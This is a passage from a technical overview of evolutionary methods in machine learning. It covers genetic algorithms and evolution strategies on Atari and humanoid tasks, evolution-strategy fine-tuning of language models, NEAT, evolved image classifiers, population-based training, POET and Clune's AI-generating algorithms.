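More surprisingly, random search beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player has to jump back and forth across moving rows of ice to build an igloo, and then go inside. The best network that random search found did this with a series of 17 actions, repeated it on a harder level, and scored 3,620 in a single episode. Its median score over 200 episodes with slightly different starts was 3,170. A typical random search reached 1,164, which was still higher than the 797 that DQN averaged after more than a week of training.

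One reason, Such and colleagues suggested, is that DQN's occasional random actions are unlikely to produce 17 correct jumps in a row. A network with random weights always responds to the same picture in the same way, so if it happens to respond well to a row of ice, it will keep jumping. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm overtook DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection had taken place. A high score in such games is weak evidence that a method trains networks well, and beating DQN there mostly shows that DQN did badly on games that weren't very hard. An overall count of wins mixes these games with others that were much harder to do well in by chance. Random search reached only 503 in Seaquest, where DQN scored 5,861, and 36 in Enduro, where DQN scored 729.

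### The humanoid again

The genetic algorithm did much worse at walking. It took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies to reach a slightly worse result, even though its network had about 167,000 weights, far fewer than the Atari network. This factor seems to compare generations, since the genetic algorithm needed about 1,500 and evolution strategies about 100. The gap was wider in episodes. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared humanoids from both methods that scored about 6,000. Evolution strategies had used one million episodes, and the genetic algorithm 62.5 million.

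Such and colleagues could not explain the difference. One likely factor is how much information each method uses from its tests. Evolution strategies combine the scores of thousands of copies into one step, so even poor copies help set its direction. The genetic algorithm discards 95% of its humanoids and mutates the survivors' children at random, without using the other scores. Its mutations also had to be about a ninth the size of those in evolution strategies, because larger ones too rarely preserved the ability to walk.

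### Searching for novelty

Sometimes a better search for reward doesn't help, because following the reward leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, but a fitness function that measures only how close the fingers are to freedom would penalize that move.

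Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for doing something new. The experimenter first decides how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, it can be the place where the robot ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (distance to μ₁ + … + distance to μₖ)

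If k is 2 and the nearest earlier robots stopped 3 and 5 steps away, the novelty is 4. A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores close to zero. The genetic algorithm then runs as usual, with novelty in place of fitness. As robots fill the easy parts of the maze, later ones can score well only by reaching somewhere new, and eventually one reaches the goal. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with small networks, novelty search solved mazes in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. It also produced two-legged robots that walked further.

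Such and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with a network of more than four million weights that took an overhead image of the maze as input. The maze has dead ends that lead toward the goal, so a robot that always tries to get closer gets trapped. The genetic algorithm reached the goal when it selected for novelty but got stuck when it selected for reward. Evolution strategies, DQN and A2C (a close relative of A3C) also got stuck.

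This is good evidence that reward can mislead very different methods in the same way, but weaker evidence about how evolution compares with gradient descent. The researchers gave DQN and A2C only their standard ways of exploring, and acknowledged that better ones might have helped. Novelty search can also be combined with evolution strategies. A robot's final position is an unusually convenient description of behaviour, because a maze has a limited number of places to stop and the goal is one of them. Lehman and Stanley recommended novelty search for tasks where behaviour is easy to describe and the possibilities are limited. In a task with endless useless ways to behave differently, the search could keep producing them.

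### Evolution or estimated gradient descent?

Researchers disagree about whether evolution strategies count as evolution. Such and colleagues classed them as a gradient method and presented their own genetic algorithm as the real test of evolution. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) calls them gradient-free because they never calculate a gradient by backpropagation, but it also attributes the OpenAI version's need for data to its "gradient approximation". The disagreement is partly about words. The random changes resemble mutations and the scores resemble fitness, but no changed copy survives to have offspring. The method uses all the copies to work out one step, then discards them.

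Lehman and colleagues argued that evolution strategies find different networks from those gradient descent would find, because they improve the average score of the whole cloud rather than the score of the network at its centre. On a simple test landscape shaped like a ring of high ground around a hole, a large cloud settled with its centre in the hole, where the score was zero, because most of the cloud then lay on the ring. The maze is a more practical example. In eight of ten runs, evolution strategies got stuck even before the dead end that trapped the genetic algorithm, apparently at a narrow corridor. Some copies could probably get through, but if enough of the others hit the walls, going forward lowered the average score.

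The same effect can be useful. Lehman and colleagues took humanoid-control networks that scored about 6,000 and randomly changed their weights by as much as evolution strategies do in training. Networks trained with evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than those trained with TRPO or the genetic algorithm. It was still unknown whether this makes them better at anything else, such as coping with unfamiliar ground.

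Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues replied in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) with a proof that the two methods become nearly equivalent as the number of weights grows. Finite differences, the textbook way to estimate a slope, change the weights and divide the resulting change in score by the size of the step. Evolution strategies make random changes of varying length and don't divide by that length. But the length hardly varies when there are many weights. If σ is the standard deviation of the change to each weight, a random change to n weights has a length of about σ√n, give or take 0.7σ. For a million weights that is 1,000σ, with a variation of less than 0.1%. Dividing by the length then only rescales the step, so both methods move the weights in nearly the same direction.

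The proof and the humanoid experiment are compatible. Raisbeck and colleagues showed that evolution strategies match finite differences that use changes of the same size. Both follow the slope at the centre of the cloud only if those changes are small. In the humanoid experiment, σ was 0.02 and a typical change had a length of about 8. The TRPO networks lost much more of their performance under changes of that size, which suggests they were not small. Raisbeck and colleagues doubted that the method would work well with changes too large to follow the ordinary slope, but ran no experiments on this.

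An evolution strategy with real selection did about as well as OpenAI's version. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested one from the 1970s on eight Atari games, with a network of 1.7 million weights. In each generation it made 798 changed copies of the network, kept the best 50 and moved to their weighted average. It was significantly better than the paper's reimplementation of OpenAI's version in 9 of 24 pairs of runs and worse in 7. Its results varied a lot. In Pong, its three runs averaged 21, 11 and −10 points, while OpenAI's version got the maximum of 21 every time.

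The older method also adds up random changes and gives more weight to those that scored well, though it doesn't explicitly estimate a slope. It differs mainly in ignoring the copies outside the top 50. An explicit gradient formula is therefore unnecessary, but averaging many random changes into one step may still be important. The plain genetic algorithm never averages changes, and it needed over 60 times as many episodes to learn to walk.

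Evolution strategies, as Salimans and colleagues used them, are best described as gradient descent with an estimated slope, applied to a blurred version of the reward. Their success shows that scores alone can train a network with over a million weights when the exact slope is unavailable. It is weaker evidence that the kind of mutation and selection that produced brains could do the same. The genetic algorithm is a closer test of that.

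## Does evolutionary search still work as networks grow?

The networks that OpenAI and Uber trained by evolution in 2017 had at most a few million weights. Large language models have billions, and for geometric reasons few researchers expected evolutionary search to work at that scale.

### Why more weights should make the search harder

A network with d weights can move in d independent directions, and its score rises fastest in one direction, called the best direction here. Another direction's alignment with it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the best direction is one of d directions at right angles to one another, the squares of a random direction's alignments with all d add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. A random direction's alignment with the best one is therefore typically about 1/√d, or 1/2,000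 for a network with four million weights.

Evolution strategies improve on a single guess by combining many, which gives the true slope plus noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the noise for n random directions, each tested forwards and backwards on an even slope. Its squared length averages (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the slope. Nearly all of the noise is at right angles to the slope, so Pythagoras' theorem gives:

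alignment ≈ 1 / √(1 + d/n) = √(n / (n + d))

With 1,440 trials and four million weights, roughly the scale of the 2017 experiments, the alignment is √(1,440 / 4,001,440), or about 0.02. The estimated direction is then about 89 degrees away from the best one, and a short step along it gains only 2% as much as an equally long step in the best direction. As long as there are far fewer trials than weights, doubling the alignment takes four times as many trials.

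The formula also supports the 2017 reply by Salimans and colleagues that the difficulty of the search depends on the problem's effective number of dimensions. Suppose the score depends on only 1,000 of the four million directions. Noise in the other directions moves the weights but doesn't change the score. Within the 1,000 directions that matter, the same 1,440 trials give an alignment of √(1,440 / 2,440), or 0.77. The formula alone therefore can't predict whether evolution will fail on a large network, because nobody knows in advance how many directions matter.

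### A test with an exact answer

With labelled images, unlike games, researchers can calculate the exact slope and compare the estimate with it. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) therefore used handwritten digits to measure how closely evolution strategies follow the slope. The network had 3,274,634 weights, and each step tested 10,000 randomly changed copies of it, all on the same 50 images.

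The correlation between the estimated and exact slopes, which is nearly the same as alignment, stayed at about 0.039 for all 2,000 steps. The formula gives 0.039 for 5,000 directions, which fits the measurement if the copies came in opposite pairs, with each pair testing one direction. The network still classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% after the same number of gradient descent steps. That is more than twice as many errors, but a small loss for steps that pointed almost at right angles to the best direction. One likely reason is that the noise differs from step to step and partly cancels, while the useful part adds up. Ordinary gradient descent also works with rough slopes. In this experiment, the exact slopes for two random sets of 50 images had a correlation of only 0.39.

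Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the exact slope until its correlation matched that of evolution strategies. The network learned almost identically, including small ups and downs, so they could use this substitute, which required much less computation, to predict longer runs. After 40,000 steps, the network reached 98.39% accuracy with a correlation of 0.04, 98.99% with 0.20, and 99.11% with the exact slope. Evolution strategies themselves needed about 274,000 copies of the network in a single step to reach a correlation of 0.20.

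A step with 10,000 copies takes over 3,000 times as much arithmetic as a step of gradient descent, because a backward pass takes only about twice as much as a forward pass. To reach 99% with evolution strategies in practice, the researchers switched to a network of 28,938 weights and tested 50,000 copies per step, more than the network had weights. They didn't recommend the method for labelled data, but thought it had better prospects in reinforcement learning.

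### Fine-tuning whole language models

By 2025, models had grown about a thousandfold, which made the argument from geometry look much stronger. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used evolutionary search to fine-tune all the weights of pretrained language models, testing only 30 changed copies per step. For seven billion weights, the formula gives an alignment of about 0.00007.

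Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods widely used for language models. All methods used the same number of training questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
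|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning's final score with less than a fifth of the training questions. The researchers used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each. Qiu and colleagues suggested that such a small population might be enough because fine-tuning has few effective dimensions, as the 2017 reply would imply.

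The size of the advantage is less certain. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO scored higher on Countdown. With the Llama model of a billion weights, evolution strategies scored 15.2%, close to the earlier 16.8%, but GRPO scored 37.6%. The original reinforcement learning runs may therefore have been weak, at least for that model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the two methods on a Qwen model with four billion weights, where evolution strategies scored 78.6% and GRPO 74.5%. Which method does better seems to depend on the model and the settings, but all three papers found that 30 copies per step could produce large improvements in models with a billion weights or more.

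The two methods also improve models in different ways. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had fine-tuned models answer each question many times. GRPO raised the average chance of a correct first answer more, but evolution strategies did better when one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts was enough. In 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier of two settings, GRPO left the model less likely to find a correct answer in that many attempts than it was before fine-tuning, apparently because it made the model's answers too similar.

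### Do evolution strategies make models forget?

If the score depends on only a few directions, most of each random change doesn't help with the task. It still alters the model and could damage abilities the task doesn't test. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning with evolution strategies can make a model forget earlier abilities. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. With evolution strategies, Countdown scores had almost stopped rising after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag scores kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, HellaSwag scores stayed stable. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did and changed nearly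 all of them, whereas GRPO left around 95% practically unchanged. The researchers attributed the forgetting to these differences in how much the weights changed and how many of them did.

Hoy and colleagues explained where the movement comes from. In directions that don't affect the score, evolution strategies take a random walk. Each step adds noise with a variance of α²/N to every weight, where α is the step size and N the number of copies. After T steps with d weights, the squared distance from the starting point is:

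distance² = α² × d × T / N

Their runs used a step size of 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 steps for each of four tasks, learned one after another. With four billion weights, random drift alone would give a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was random drift. GRPO reached similar accuracy on the tasks but moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8. This fits both sides of the 2017 argument, since nearly all of the search's movement was random, but the useful remainder was enough to learn the tasks.

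The drift did some harm. Over the four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 steps per task, the model got clearly worse at the tasks it had learned earlier, but with 100 its performance stayed fairly stable.

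In August 2026, Ba and colleagues replied that large weight changes need not cause forgetting. When they undid all but the larger changes that evolution strategies had made, the model kept its improvement on the task, so most of the changes had little effect on task performance. With suitable training settings, the model also largely kept its other abilities. They thought overfitting to small training sets better explained the earlier results.

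Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task. But GRPO used the same number without causing forgetting, so the small training set can't be the whole explanation unless evolution strategies overfit more easily. The effect of extra steps is consistent with either drift or overfitting, because both increase with training. Increasing the number of copies while keeping the examples and steps the same would be a more direct test. By the random-walk formula, four times as many copies would halve the drift, which should reduce forgetting if drift is the cause. On present evidence, forgetting is a risk with evolution strategies but not inevitable.

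### Random guesses around a pretrained network

Thirty copies may be enough because useful changes are common near pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this by making 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. About half of all tiny changes raise the score on any smooth slope, but only by a tiny amount, so they counted changes that raised it by a set margin, such as five percentage points. The share of such changes grew steadily with model size. Most of the improved variants were better at one kind of task and worse at others.

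They then used these variants in a method called RandOpt. It makes several thousand randomly changed copies of a pretrained model all at once, rather than in successive steps, scores each one on a small set of examples, and keeps the best 50. These 50 variants then vote on the answer to each new question. With equal training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most tests. On a cluster of 200 processors, it brought a seven-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

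This comparison favours RandOpt because it takes a vote among 50 variants' answers, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO usually gave a single answer. Voting raised the other methods' scores too, to about 79% on Countdown with the seven-billion-weight model. RandOpt was also much less effective when it kept only the best variant.

Some of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt brought a model with three billion weights to 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. GRPO's gains came from a similar mix of the two. RandOpt's gains levelled off with larger models and more guesses, and Gan and Isola thought further gains might require searching far from the pretrained weights.

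*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* offers an explanation for both the successes and the limits. In this paper, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (November 2026) argued that fine-tuning mostly switches on abilities that a model already has. They froze 18 language models and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to that layer's output. The list was the same for every input, so only the frozen model could distinguish one question from another. Average accuracy over 17 tasks still rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, reached 74.5%.

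They also took models fine-tuned with LoRA and kept only the part of the fine-tuning's effect that was the same for every input. When the task was to apply a rule the model already knew, such as copying the input, this part preserved 92% of the improvement. It preserved 74% when the task used an arbitrary rule that the model could learn only from the new examples, such as a letter cipher. Random changes near pretrained weights can therefore succeed by finding an ability the model already has, which is easier than creating a new one.

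### Starting from scratch

Pretraining has to create those abilities, and two results suggest that creating them takes a much larger search. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to networks with no pretraining, scores stayed near zero at every size. They also tested a small network that predicted how simple curves continue. Without pretraining, random changes hardly affected its predictions. After it had learned several kinds of curve, random changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new example well.

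Testing far more copies is difficult on graphics processors, which are fast when they can load one table of weights and use it for many inputs. If every copy has its own random change to every weight, the processor must load a new table for each copy and spends most of its time moving numbers around. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoided this with a method called EGGROLL, which uses low-rank changes. For a table with m rows and n columns, it draws a list a of m random numbers and a list b of n, then changes the weight in row i and column j in proportion to aᵢ × bⱼ. If a is (1, −2) and b is (3, 0.5), the products are 3 and 0.5 in the first row and −6 and −1 in the second. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

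For an input x and a table of weights W, the output of a changed copy is:

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

Here σ is the size of the change, and b·x is a single number, the sum of the products of the matching entries of b and x. All copies can use the same table W, and the correction for each takes little computation. For models with a billion weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

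Each change is very restricted because every row is a multiple of b. But a step adds up many changes with different lists, and the total can be any table. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 table. They also constructed a case in which the shortcut pushes the weights away from the best solution, though the distortion shrinks as the random changes get smaller.

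Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. It had about 4.9 million weights and learned to predict text one character at a time. They measured its error in bits per byte, where 8 would be a blind guess among 256 possible characters and lower is better. With the largest population it reached 3.40, while a transformer trained by plain gradient descent reached 3.58. The two sides of the comparison had little in common:

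| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Recurrent, 6 layers of width 256 | Transformer, 6 layers of width 256 |
| Numbers used | 8-bit integers | 32-bit decimal numbers |
| Optimiser | EGGROLL, up to 1,048,576 copies per step | Plain gradient descent |
| Text per step | 16 sequences | 16 sequences |
| Computing time on graphics processors | About 180 times as much | 1 |
| Test error, bits per byte | 3.40 | 3.58 |

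Plain gradient descent is a weak baseline because researchers usually train transformers with optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight. Both results are also poor, since an error of 3.40 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely characters each time, and 3.58 bits to choosing among about 12. The experiment is better evidence that evolution can train a language model whose integer arithmetic rules out ordinary backpropagation, and that it can use extra computation to learn more from the same amount of text.

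The largest population had about a fifth as many copies as the model had weights. If the copies came in opposite pairs, the formula gives an alignment of about 0.3, which is high enough to expect good progress even if every weight matters. A population of 2 did far worse. A model with seven billion weights would need about 1.5 billion copies per step to keep the same ratio. Fewer might be enough if pretraining has far fewer effective dimensions than weights, but the experiment didn't measure that.

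Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a pretrained model with 14 billion weights. Its score on AIME25, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, rose from 7% to 33% after 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. That model had nearly 3,000 times as many weights as the one they trained from scratch, so the number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard the search will be. The starting point seems to matter much more, and gradient descent produced the starting point for the large language models that evolution has fine-tuned successfully.

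## What else could evolution design besides a network's weights?

Backpropagation calculates a slope for every weight, but many other choices about a network have no slope to follow. For example, a network can have 12 or 13 layers, but not 12.5. Researchers usually work out by trial and error which layers to connect, how fast the network should learn and what it should train on. An evolutionary search can make these choices too, because it needs only a score for each design, and a design has far fewer parts to search over than a network has weights. In the late 2010s, researchers therefore used evolution to choose a design and gradient descent to train it.

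### NEAT

An influential earlier method evolved structure and weights together. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, called it NEAT, from the initials of "NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies". It works as follows:

1. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden units. Its genome is a list of connections, each with a weight and an identifying number.
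2. Mutations change weights, add a connection, or insert a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. The connection into a new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.
3. Every new connection gets the next unused number, and descendants keep that number.
4. To cross two networks, the algorithm lines up connections that have the same number and takes each from either parent at random. Connections that only one parent has come from the fitter parent.
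5. The algorithm groups similar networks into species and divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. A new structure usually lowers fitness at first, and this gives it time to improve while it competes mainly with its own kind.

NEAT addresses the permutation problem by using innovation numbers to match connections by ancestry instead of position. It still can't match two units that evolved separately to do the same job.

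For small networks, the distance between two genomes is the number of unmatched connections plus 0.4 times the average difference between matching weights. Genomes less than 3 apart can share a species. For example, two genomes with two unmatched connections and an average weight difference of 1 are 2.4 apart, so they can share a species, but a third unmatched connection would raise the distance to 3.4 and separate them.

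Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart with two poles of different lengths hinged to it. The network had to move the cart so that both poles stayed up for 30 simulated minutes. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version | Networks tested before success, on average | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
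| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure with 10 hidden units | 30,239 | 80% |

Starting with small networks made the greatest difference to speed, while species mainly prevented failures. Crossover reduced the number of tests by about a third, which is some of the better evidence that it can help when the parents' parts line up. In a harder version, without the speeds of the cart and poles as inputs, NEAT needed 33,184 tests and the best method with a fixed structure needed 169,466, mostly because the other method got stuck and restarted about four times per solution. The networks were also tiny, and NEAT's solutions to the easier task never had more than four hidden units.

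### Google's evolved image classifiers

Fifteen years later, researchers at Google evolved the structure of much larger networks and used gradient descent to train the weights. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each of the 1,000 networks in the population started with a single layer and no convolutions. Each of 250 machines repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and made a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could, for example, insert or remove a convolutional layer, add a skip connection or change the learning rate. The copy inherited its parent's weights wherever a layer's shape had not changed. The machine then trained the copy for 25,600 steps and measured its accuracy on images held back from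 training.

| Version | Test accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, average of five runs | 94.1% | 9 × 10^19 |
| Evolution without inherited weights | 92.2% | 9 × 10^19 |
| Random search (mutation without selection) | 87.3% | 2 × 10^17 |

All three versions ran on the same hardware for the same time, but random search did about 450 times less arithmetic. It produced many small, poor networks that trained quickly, so the machines spent much of their time on setup. The gap of nearly seven points therefore reflects training larger networks for longer as well as choosing better ones.

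The best evolved network reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a hand-designed residual network and 96.7% for the best hand-designed network. The search space included a hand-designed network that reached 96.0%, but evolution did not find it. Evolution also often discarded skip connections, although they had been one of the clearest improvements in hand-designed networks. The researchers tried three kinds of crossover, and none improved the results.

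Real, Aggarwal and colleagues then got better results with a much narrower search in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). They fixed the network's overall layout and let evolution design only two small building blocks, which the network repeats many times. A mutation either rewired one input inside a block or replaced one operation with another from a fixed list. The algorithm drew 25 networks at random from a population of 100, copied and mutated the most accurate of them, and deleted the oldest network in the population. Since even accurate networks were eventually deleted, a design that had one lucky training run survived only if its descendants also trained well.

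This setup allowed a fair comparison with reinforcement learning, because other researchers had created the same search space for that method. In their version, a separate network proposes designs and receives each design's accuracy as its reward. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same training code and up to 20,000 networks per run. One run took 450 graphics processors about seven days. Evolution improved fastest early on and reached half its final accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took. By the end, both methods beat random search and were about equally accurate, but the evolved networks needed less arithmetic per image.

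They then enlarged the best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet:

| Network | Weights | Right on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed network in the comparison | 79.5 million | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A, found by reinforcement learning | 88.9 million | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 86.7 million | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged further | 469 million | 83.9% |

This was the first evolved network to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, and its 83.9% accuracy was a record at the time. But people had chosen the overall layout, the list of operations and the final size, and reinforcement learning did almost exactly as well when it searched the same set of possible networks. Much of the success probably came from this search space, where any reasonable search method could find good networks.

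### Evolving the training settings

Even with a fixed structure, a network's results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step of gradient descent. The usual remedy is to train many networks with different settings and keep the best. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the runs learn from one another while they were still in progress:

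1. Start a population of networks with random weights and random settings, and train each by gradient descent.
2. At intervals, rank the networks by the score that matters, which need not be the error that gradient descent is reducing.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continue training.

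The researchers illustrated the benefit of copying with a toy problem. The score was 1.2 − (a² + b²), and two runs started at a = b = 0.9, where the score was −0.42. One run could reduce only a, and the other only b. Separately, each got its number to zero and stopped at about 0.39. When the weaker run copied the better one's position every four steps and slightly changed its direction, they reached the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

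On real tasks, they compared the method with random search over settings, using the same number of networks trained for just as long. In a set of three-dimensional mazes and similar tasks, the average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games it rose from 147% to 181%, and on small StarCraft II exercises only from 36% to 39%. For English-to-German translation, where people had already tuned the settings extensively, the BLEU score rose from 22.30 to 22.65. The learning rate that evolved there followed nearly the same course as the hand-tuned one, rising sharply at first and then falling. Changing the settings during training was important, since networks trained from the start with the population's final settings did worse.

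The method takes no longer than one ordinary training run, but *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) points out that its total computation is that of one run times the size of the population. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, and 20 to 40 were usually enough. The selection also favors short-term gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, whereas copying whichever networks currently perform best can lead to poor performance later. A network that lowers its rate early may perform better for a while, and its copies may then replace the rest of the population.

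### Evolving the tasks

Researchers had also chosen the tasks in all these experiments. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved tasks together with the networks that learned them. The tasks were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, described by a few numbers such as the width of gaps, the height of stumps and the roughness of the ground. POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

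1. It trains each walker on its own course. Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies for this, with 512 changed copies per step, though other training methods could take their place.
2. At intervals, it mutates courses whose walkers score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Courses unlike earlier ones get priority, much as in novelty search. When there are more than 20, the oldest go.
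3. It also tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Courses received copies of walkers from other courses roughly 19,000 times, and about half the time one of the copies replaced the course's current walker. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand up and jump. It then returned to the flat course, replaced the kneeling walker, and improved to a score of 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

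To test whether the detours were necessary, the researchers trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had created and solved, with five attempts per course of up to 16,000 steps each. The best scores ranged from 13.6 on a course with high stumps to 39.6 on a rough one, far below the 230 that counted as solving a course. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle and stay there.

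Walkers did better when they started on flat ground and the obstacles became harder step by step until they matched one of POET's courses. This gradual curriculum often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two harder ones. Without transfers between courses, POET solved none at the hardest level.

These results are good evidence that a direct route can fail where a roundabout one succeeds, but the comparison favours POET in two ways. All the target courses were ones POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum also got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target, while POET had trained up to 20 walkers at once. Each full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. POET could never have produced a task other than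 walking over obstacles, because the numbers that describe a course can't represent anything else.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of POET's inventors, proposed combining such methods to produce general intelligence. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described an "AI-generating algorithm" with three parts:

- a search for network structures, as in the work on AmoebaNet
- a search for learning algorithms, so that the resulting network learns new tasks quickly
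- a generator of tasks to learn from, of which POET was an early example.

The search for learning algorithms needs two loops. In one version, an outer loop trains a recurrent network on many related tasks and rewards it for learning each one quickly. In the inner loop, the network works on a single task with its weights fixed and learns by changing its internal signals. The outer loop can be slow and wasteful, as evolution was, if it produces a system that learns from few examples, as people do. By 2019 this approach had worked only on fairly simple tasks.

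Clune contrasted this with what he called the manual path, in which researchers invent the parts of intelligence one by one and then assemble them. He listed dozens of candidate parts and thought that combining them might take a team as large as the Apollo programme's. He thought his own route was more likely to produce general intelligence first, for several reasons. Learned systems had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision after 2012. His approach could readily use more computing as it became available, and small teams could start on it at once. Evolution had also produced general intelligence this way before.

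The history of computer vision only partly supports him. The networks that won image-recognition contests after 2012 learned their weights, but people invented convolution, rectified linear units and skip connections. Evolved networks later beat them by a percentage point or two, using operations that people had supplied.

Clune wrote that he had "high uncertainty" about his prediction and that either path could win. He expected the manual path to produce better systems in the short to medium term, partly because it needs less computing. He also said the manual path might need only a few parts, in which case it would look much like his own approach.

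Clune did not estimate how much computation the approach would need in total. He predicted that researchers would find the principles that made evolution productive, and that this would reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had been unable to say in 2012 how large such savings might be. No one knew how to score a task generator, either. Clune suggested rewarding tasks that a learner masters faster if it has practised on earlier ones, but he expected that none of his ideas would work without changes.

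He also objected to calling this an evolutionary approach, because gradient descent could run the outer loop too. He considered it more dangerous than the manual path, because its designers would have less control over the values of what it produced and a breakthrough could come without much warning.

### When a language model writes the mutations

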